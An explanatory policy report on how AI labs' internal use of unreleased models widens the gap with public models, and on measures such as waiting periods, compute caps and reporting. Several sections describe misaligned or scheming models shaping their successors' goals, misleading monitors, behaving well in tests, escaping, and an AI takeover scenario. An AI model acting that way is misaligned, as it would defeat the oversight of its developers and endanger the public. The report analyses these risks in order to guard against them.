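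SB 53 relies heavily on companies to report truthfully. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, says the law lets companies design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check their claims. Kwon and Casper find no independent way to verify what companies report about internal use. By contrast, they note that government inspectors work inside nuclear plants, and drug companies submit trial plans and results before a drug goes on sale.

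California may make it harder for labs to keep internal use undisclosed. On November 18, the Governor announced recommendations for independent testing during training, development and deployment, and for transparency about automated AI research (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would also gain the power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These are only proposals, but the state has recently enacted laws to set up independent organisations that assess AI systems and a register of AI auditors. Testing during training would give outsiders a chance to learn about a model before the lab's staff began to rely on it.

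## What this means for the risks of internal use and automated research

A model that no customer has used can still do serious harm. METR contrasts AI with cars and toys, which manufacturers test before sale because the main danger is to their users. It thinks powerful AI is more like dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strict security long before anyone uses them.

### How harm can arise before release

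A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could pass those goals on to its successors. Labs use their models to write training data and to grade newer models' answers. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn that a model could tamper with both. If a misaligned model gives slightly higher scores to answers that reflect its own goals, reinforcement learning makes its successor more likely to give such answers, and that successor may later grade the model after it.

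Stix and colleagues worry most about "scheming" models, which hide their goals, because a lab would give such a model more resources as the model took over more of the research. Mills's sources say that models misled monitors about their reasoning. The models may have done so just to earn a reward, but the same behavior would make a plan to influence their successors harder to detect.

A few people could also gain too much power. If one company had AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion and strategy, the people who controlled it could use it against rivals, regulators or voters before outsiders understood what had changed. Stix and colleagues fear that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. The same people could train the AI to be loyal to them, and it could then build successors that were also loyal to them. This danger is more speculative than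 theft or misuse because it depends on one company getting far ahead of the others.

Thieves can steal a model before its release. METR points out that even if a lab withdraws a model from sale or stops its staff from using it, someone can still steal the weights for as long as the lab keeps them. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than one on sale, and perhaps harder, so the risk of theft is not a reason to release it. However, a better model is a more tempting target. METR acknowledges that secrecy offers some protection, because thieves are unlikely to look for a model they have never heard of.

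Employees may not have to get around safeguards. Labs make "helpful-only" versions of their models, which do not refuse dangerous requests, partly to find out what the models can do. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos Preview to test how much it could help people with virology. An employee with access to such a model could misuse it for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, alone or on behalf of a foreign government.

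The public cannot prepare for abilities it does not know about. METR gives the example of AI that makes extremely realistic images. People who don't know that it exists are easy to deceive because they haven't learned to distrust photographs.

The Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves".

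Release would reduce some of these dangers more than others. It gives the public time to prepare and makes it harder for one group to dominate, because more people have the same tools. It does little to stop theft or misuse by employees. A lab can also keep using a misaligned model to train successors after releasing it, although millions of users may notice faults that the lab's testers missed.

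### Short delays and large gaps

If a lab uses each model internally for four months before releasing it, its public models are four months of progress behind its internal ones at the ordinary pace of research. If AI makes research five times as fast, the same delay leaves the public models behind by what would ordinarily be 20 months of progress.

| Pace of research | Progress during a four-month delay | Delay that would keep the gap at four months of progress |
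|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.7 times as fast | 6.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 5 times | 20 months | 24 days |
| 10 times | 40 months | 12 days |

The second row uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic. The table assumes a constant pace throughout the delay. If the pace instead rose steadily from normal to five times normal over the four months, the gap would be 12 months.

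Commercial pressure may not prevent this, because customers can compare a product only with others on sale. If every lab made progress five times as fast but still waited four months to release each model, the gap between internal and public models would grow from 4 months of progress to 20, measured at the old pace. No lab would lose customers to another, because all their products would improve equally fast. Each lab would have more reason to release early, since a week's head start would put its product five weeks of progress ahead. But labs can shorten safety tests and government reviews only so far. If a lab used a model internally while officials reviewed it for 30 days, that wait alone would add five months of progress to the gap.

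Outsiders would also struggle to keep up. By the time a safety researcher had spent six months studying a newly released model, the lab's internal model would be 50 months of progress ahead of it.

### Why delaying release alone may be dangerous

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 post by a member of the AI Futures Project, argues that a lab should not delay release unless it also slows development and internal use. Its main concern is a takeover by misaligned AI or by a few people who control AI.

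The post describes a cycle in which a lab uses a model internally to build a better one, then releases the better one. If the new model is able and willing to take over, it does. Otherwise, the lab uses it to build the next one. The catastrophe happens after a release, which seems a good reason to test models before release, but by then the model that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals.

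The project's scenario *AI 2027* illustrates this. A system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity only in 2030, but the time to intervene is before the lab lets Agent-4 take over its research.

The post gives several reasons to doubt that a lab could successfully withhold a dangerous model. The model might behave well in tests to hide its goals, or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. It might escape, or somebody might steal and release it. Leaders could also decide to release such a useful model because of rivalry between companies or countries.

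While a release is delayed, safety researchers outside the company cannot study or use the best models, and fewer people learn what AI can do. The post's author thinks that a limited release gives only some of the benefits of a full one. Even a published report helps, though people learn less from reading about a model than from using it. For example, Anthropic's system card made Mythos Preview's hacking ability public without giving hackers the model.

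The argument is weaker if delaying release also slows a lab's research. A lab that sells less may afford fewer chips, and a government that blocks a release may block internal use too. The author accepts that delaying releases could be a useful step toward delaying internal use, and asks people who favour releasing later for that reason to say so.

Misuse by outsiders is an obvious reason to delay release. The author thinks that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term and is likely to increase it in the long term, with an unclear effect over about one to five years. Wide release helps defenders as well as attackers, and steady releases let society adapt to one improvement at a time. A lab could instead keep its public models permanently well behind those it gives to defenders. That would cost a lot of revenue and require discipline, and a sudden jump in the capability of public models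 could catch people unprepared.

The type of misuse matters too. The author suspects that attackers have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but that models can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much. If so, a lab could release a model with strict limits on biology and keep most of the benefits of release.

The author calls faster research elsewhere "plausibly the biggest downside" of release, because it brings dangerous AI closer and shortens the leader's lead, but guesses that the benefits still outweigh this. Whether they do depends partly on how the leader would use its lead. A six-month lead is valuable for safety if the lab would spend it testing and fixing its models, but much less so if the lab would race ahead anyway.

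Competition with China makes this harder to judge. Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important American advantage is in AI computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. If so, the United States could accept a smaller lead, whether from releasing models or from slowing research. But American chips are split among companies rather than pooled in a single national project, and a Chinese lab that copies a released model needs less computing power to match it.

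The case against delaying a model's release while still using it internally is therefore strongest when the model helps a lab greatly with research but would not let customers do much harm, and weakest when it would let almost anyone cause a disaster. Mythos Preview was in between, which is why reasonable people disagreed about releasing it.

### What the measures would do to incentives

Labs and governments could respond in several ways, each of which would change the commercial reasons to sell a model.

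| Measure | Likely effect on the internal-public gap | Effect on the incentive to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Release before use in research | Customers get the model before the lab's researchers do | Strong reason to sell promptly |
| Waiting period before research use | Smaller, if the lab sells the model during the wait | Some reason to sell during the wait, unless rivals can use the model for research |
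| Later training | Little change | More reason to sell models the lab already has |
| Less computing power for AI research | Smaller, because progress is slower | More chips available for customers |
| Reports triggered by internal use | No direct effect | Withholding a model no longer saves the lab from reporting on it |

### Waiting before research use

The mildest version is Anthropic's 14-day trial, which starts when training ends. It is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require at first.

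During a wait, the lab continues its research with its previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. In a 60-day wait, the lab does work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it loses 20 days. Over six generations, it would lose 120 days. If each new model tripled the speed of research, the lab would lose 40 days per wait. Waits therefore delay research most when progress is accelerating fastest.

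Forecasters have estimated the effects with a model built by the AI Futures Project. Lifland reports the project's own results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the model's latest version to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
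|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 months later | 126 days later |
| 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 5 months later | – |

Lifland gives the results for 60 to 90 days as ranges, and the table pairs the shorter delay in each range with the 60-day wait and the longer one with the 90-day wait. All the figures are uncertain, and they assume the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The two sets of figures come from essentially the same model, so their rough agreement does not confirm that the model is right.

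Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day promise, even assuming that six more generations of Claude would be needed after rapid self-improvement begins. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days even if all research stopped during each one, and in fact it would continue. Lifland is more positive, partly because the experiment gives Anthropic practice at waiting.

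The wording also leaves a possible loophole. Anthropic has let staff use snapshots of models before training ended, and a wait that starts after training may not cover them. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter rule. Before using any snapshot for anything except safety testing, a lab would send an auditor a short code that identifies the snapshot's exact weights, then wait at least ten days. The minimum could later rise to 90 days, because some faults appear only when models work for a long time or in large groups. Training could continue during the wait, because pausing it would give labs a reason to submit fewer snapshots and would let research ideas pile up, which could produce a sudden jump when training resumed.

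If a lab must wait before using a new model to improve its successors, selling the model in the meantime becomes more attractive. But if the rule binds only that lab, rivals could buy the model and use it for their own research first, so the lab may prefer to delay the release until its wait is over. A law that applied the same wait to rivals would remove this problem among the companies it covered. Safeguards such as those on Fable 5 could also help if they reliably stopped customers from using the model for AI research.

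### Releasing a model before using it for research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that labs wait much longer, until at least nine months after a model finishes training, before using it for AI research. Labs would probably release most models long before then. The public would gain experience with those models before they could influence their successors, and labs would have time to discover whether a model was misaligned.

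This rule would give labs a commercial reason to be open. AI prices have been falling so fast that a model's abilities might sell for only 15 percent of their original price after nine months. A lab that waited to sell a model until it could use that model for research would lose most of the model's potential revenue.

But the lab would know less about the model when releasing it, since staff would have had less experience using it for demanding work. *Beware delaying public deployment* acknowledges that internal use can help a lab check a model's alignment, but favors trying new models first in settings less dangerous than AI research. A lab could use a model for ordinary office work, for instance, but auditors would then have to distinguish ordinary programming from work that improves the next model, which is often difficult.

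This measure also carries the greatest danger of misuse. If a model is too dangerous to sell, requiring the lab to release it first would keep it out of research indefinitely, unless the lab could make it safe. That may be a good outcome, but the requirement would give the lab a strong reason to convince itself that its safeguards were good enough.

### Slower training and less computing power for research

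Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not a response to any incident. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

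Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both views can be right, because a product that comes out six weeks late may lose many sales while researchers keep developing better methods to use when training starts.

How Anthropic uses the delay may matter more than the delay itself. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to safety projects. Slower training doesn't affect the models already on sale, but it makes the lab wait longer for something new to sell. A lab in this position may feel more pressure to release any models it has been withholding.

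Limiting the chips used for research could slow progress much more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping research into more capable AI at 15 percent of a lab's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think even this delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want to use the extra time to put stronger rules in place.

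A cap slows research by less than it cuts computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a model in which the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power it gets. In that model, cutting research's share of a lab's chips from 64 percent to 15 percent would roughly halve its pace.

The lab could use the freed chips to serve customers and earn more revenue, which makes this form of slowing down less commercially damaging. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a minimum of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results the lab publishes. It would also forbid labs to train on customer data, so that they could not use sales to get around the limits. Wide release would therefore still bring labs revenue, but not user data for training.

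Safety research needs chips too, and taking them from customers would reduce the lab's revenue. Gan compares what customers lose when those chips are taken from them with what they lose when the chips are taken from research into more capable AI. If that research uses a very large share of the lab's chips, moving some to safety delays new models only a little. In Gan's baseline case, taking chips from research hurts customers less once research uses more than about 64 percent of the lab's chips. According to one lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the lab should take chips from research first. However, the accounts do not show how much of that 73 percent already goes to safety, and the conclusion depends on assumptions about how customers value better models.

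elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, suggest combining a limit on research computing with a waiting period. The limit would slow research immediately, and the wait would have more effect later, when new models improved research faster.

### Reporting when internal use begins

Delaney and colleagues want a lab to write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, explaining why that use was safe. For each way a model or an employee could cause harm, the report would cover means, motive and opportunity. For a misaligned model, these might be its skill at AI research, any signs of hidden goals, and its access to the lab's code. Regulators would get details of the defences against dishonest employees in a confidential annex, because publishing those details could help someone get around the defences.

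Under current rules, a lab can often disclose less by keeping a model off the market. Requiring a report when a lab uses a model internally would remove that advantage, because the requirement would apply whether or not the lab planned to sell the model. The report could reveal an internal intelligence explosion while governments still had time to respond, though it would not force the lab to release anything and would do little by itself to slow research.

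Regulators would also need a way to check what labs reported. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a ban on using new models for research is hard to enforce without audited records of computing. A lab could obey the ban on the chips it reported and break it on others. On their proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a system in which labs log the purpose and chip use of every job, publish totals perhaps every two weeks, and let outside auditors check them. They think extra safeguards could keep errors to about 6 percent even if a lab tried to cheat. An error of 6 percentage points would still be large relative to a 15 percent cap, so the audits would be better at catching major breaches than small ones.

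### When pressure to sell adds risk

Releasing models promptly narrows the gap between internal and public models, but a lab in a hurry may cut its tests short. GPT-4 had six months of safety work before release, while METR had three weeks to test GPT-5 before it went on sale. These periods are not directly comparable, because OpenAI may have tested GPT-5 for longer internally. Still, three weeks is a short time to look for hidden goals or for faults that appear only in long tasks. Sales also pay for more chips, which speed up research, so commercial success can increase the danger as well as help to reveal it.

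Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warned that commercial incentives could cause "a race to the bottom". He hopes to counter this with a race to the top, in which companies compete to be safer. For example, he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies often become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that this makes others race too.

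Making labs liable for harm would encourage them to fix a model before selling it, but *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that it could also encourage them to keep the model internal, where it is less likely to harm outsiders directly. They could then use it to build something more dangerous. Mowshowitz supports liability but agrees with Amodei that it is not enough by itself.

Slowing down does not necessarily alarm investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the training delay, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and a much longer delay could cost far more. The AI company employees who signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

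Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not just occasional voluntary delays. If every lab had to wait, none would lose customers to a rival that released sooner. But a rule that delayed only releases would still let every lab use its best models to build better ones.
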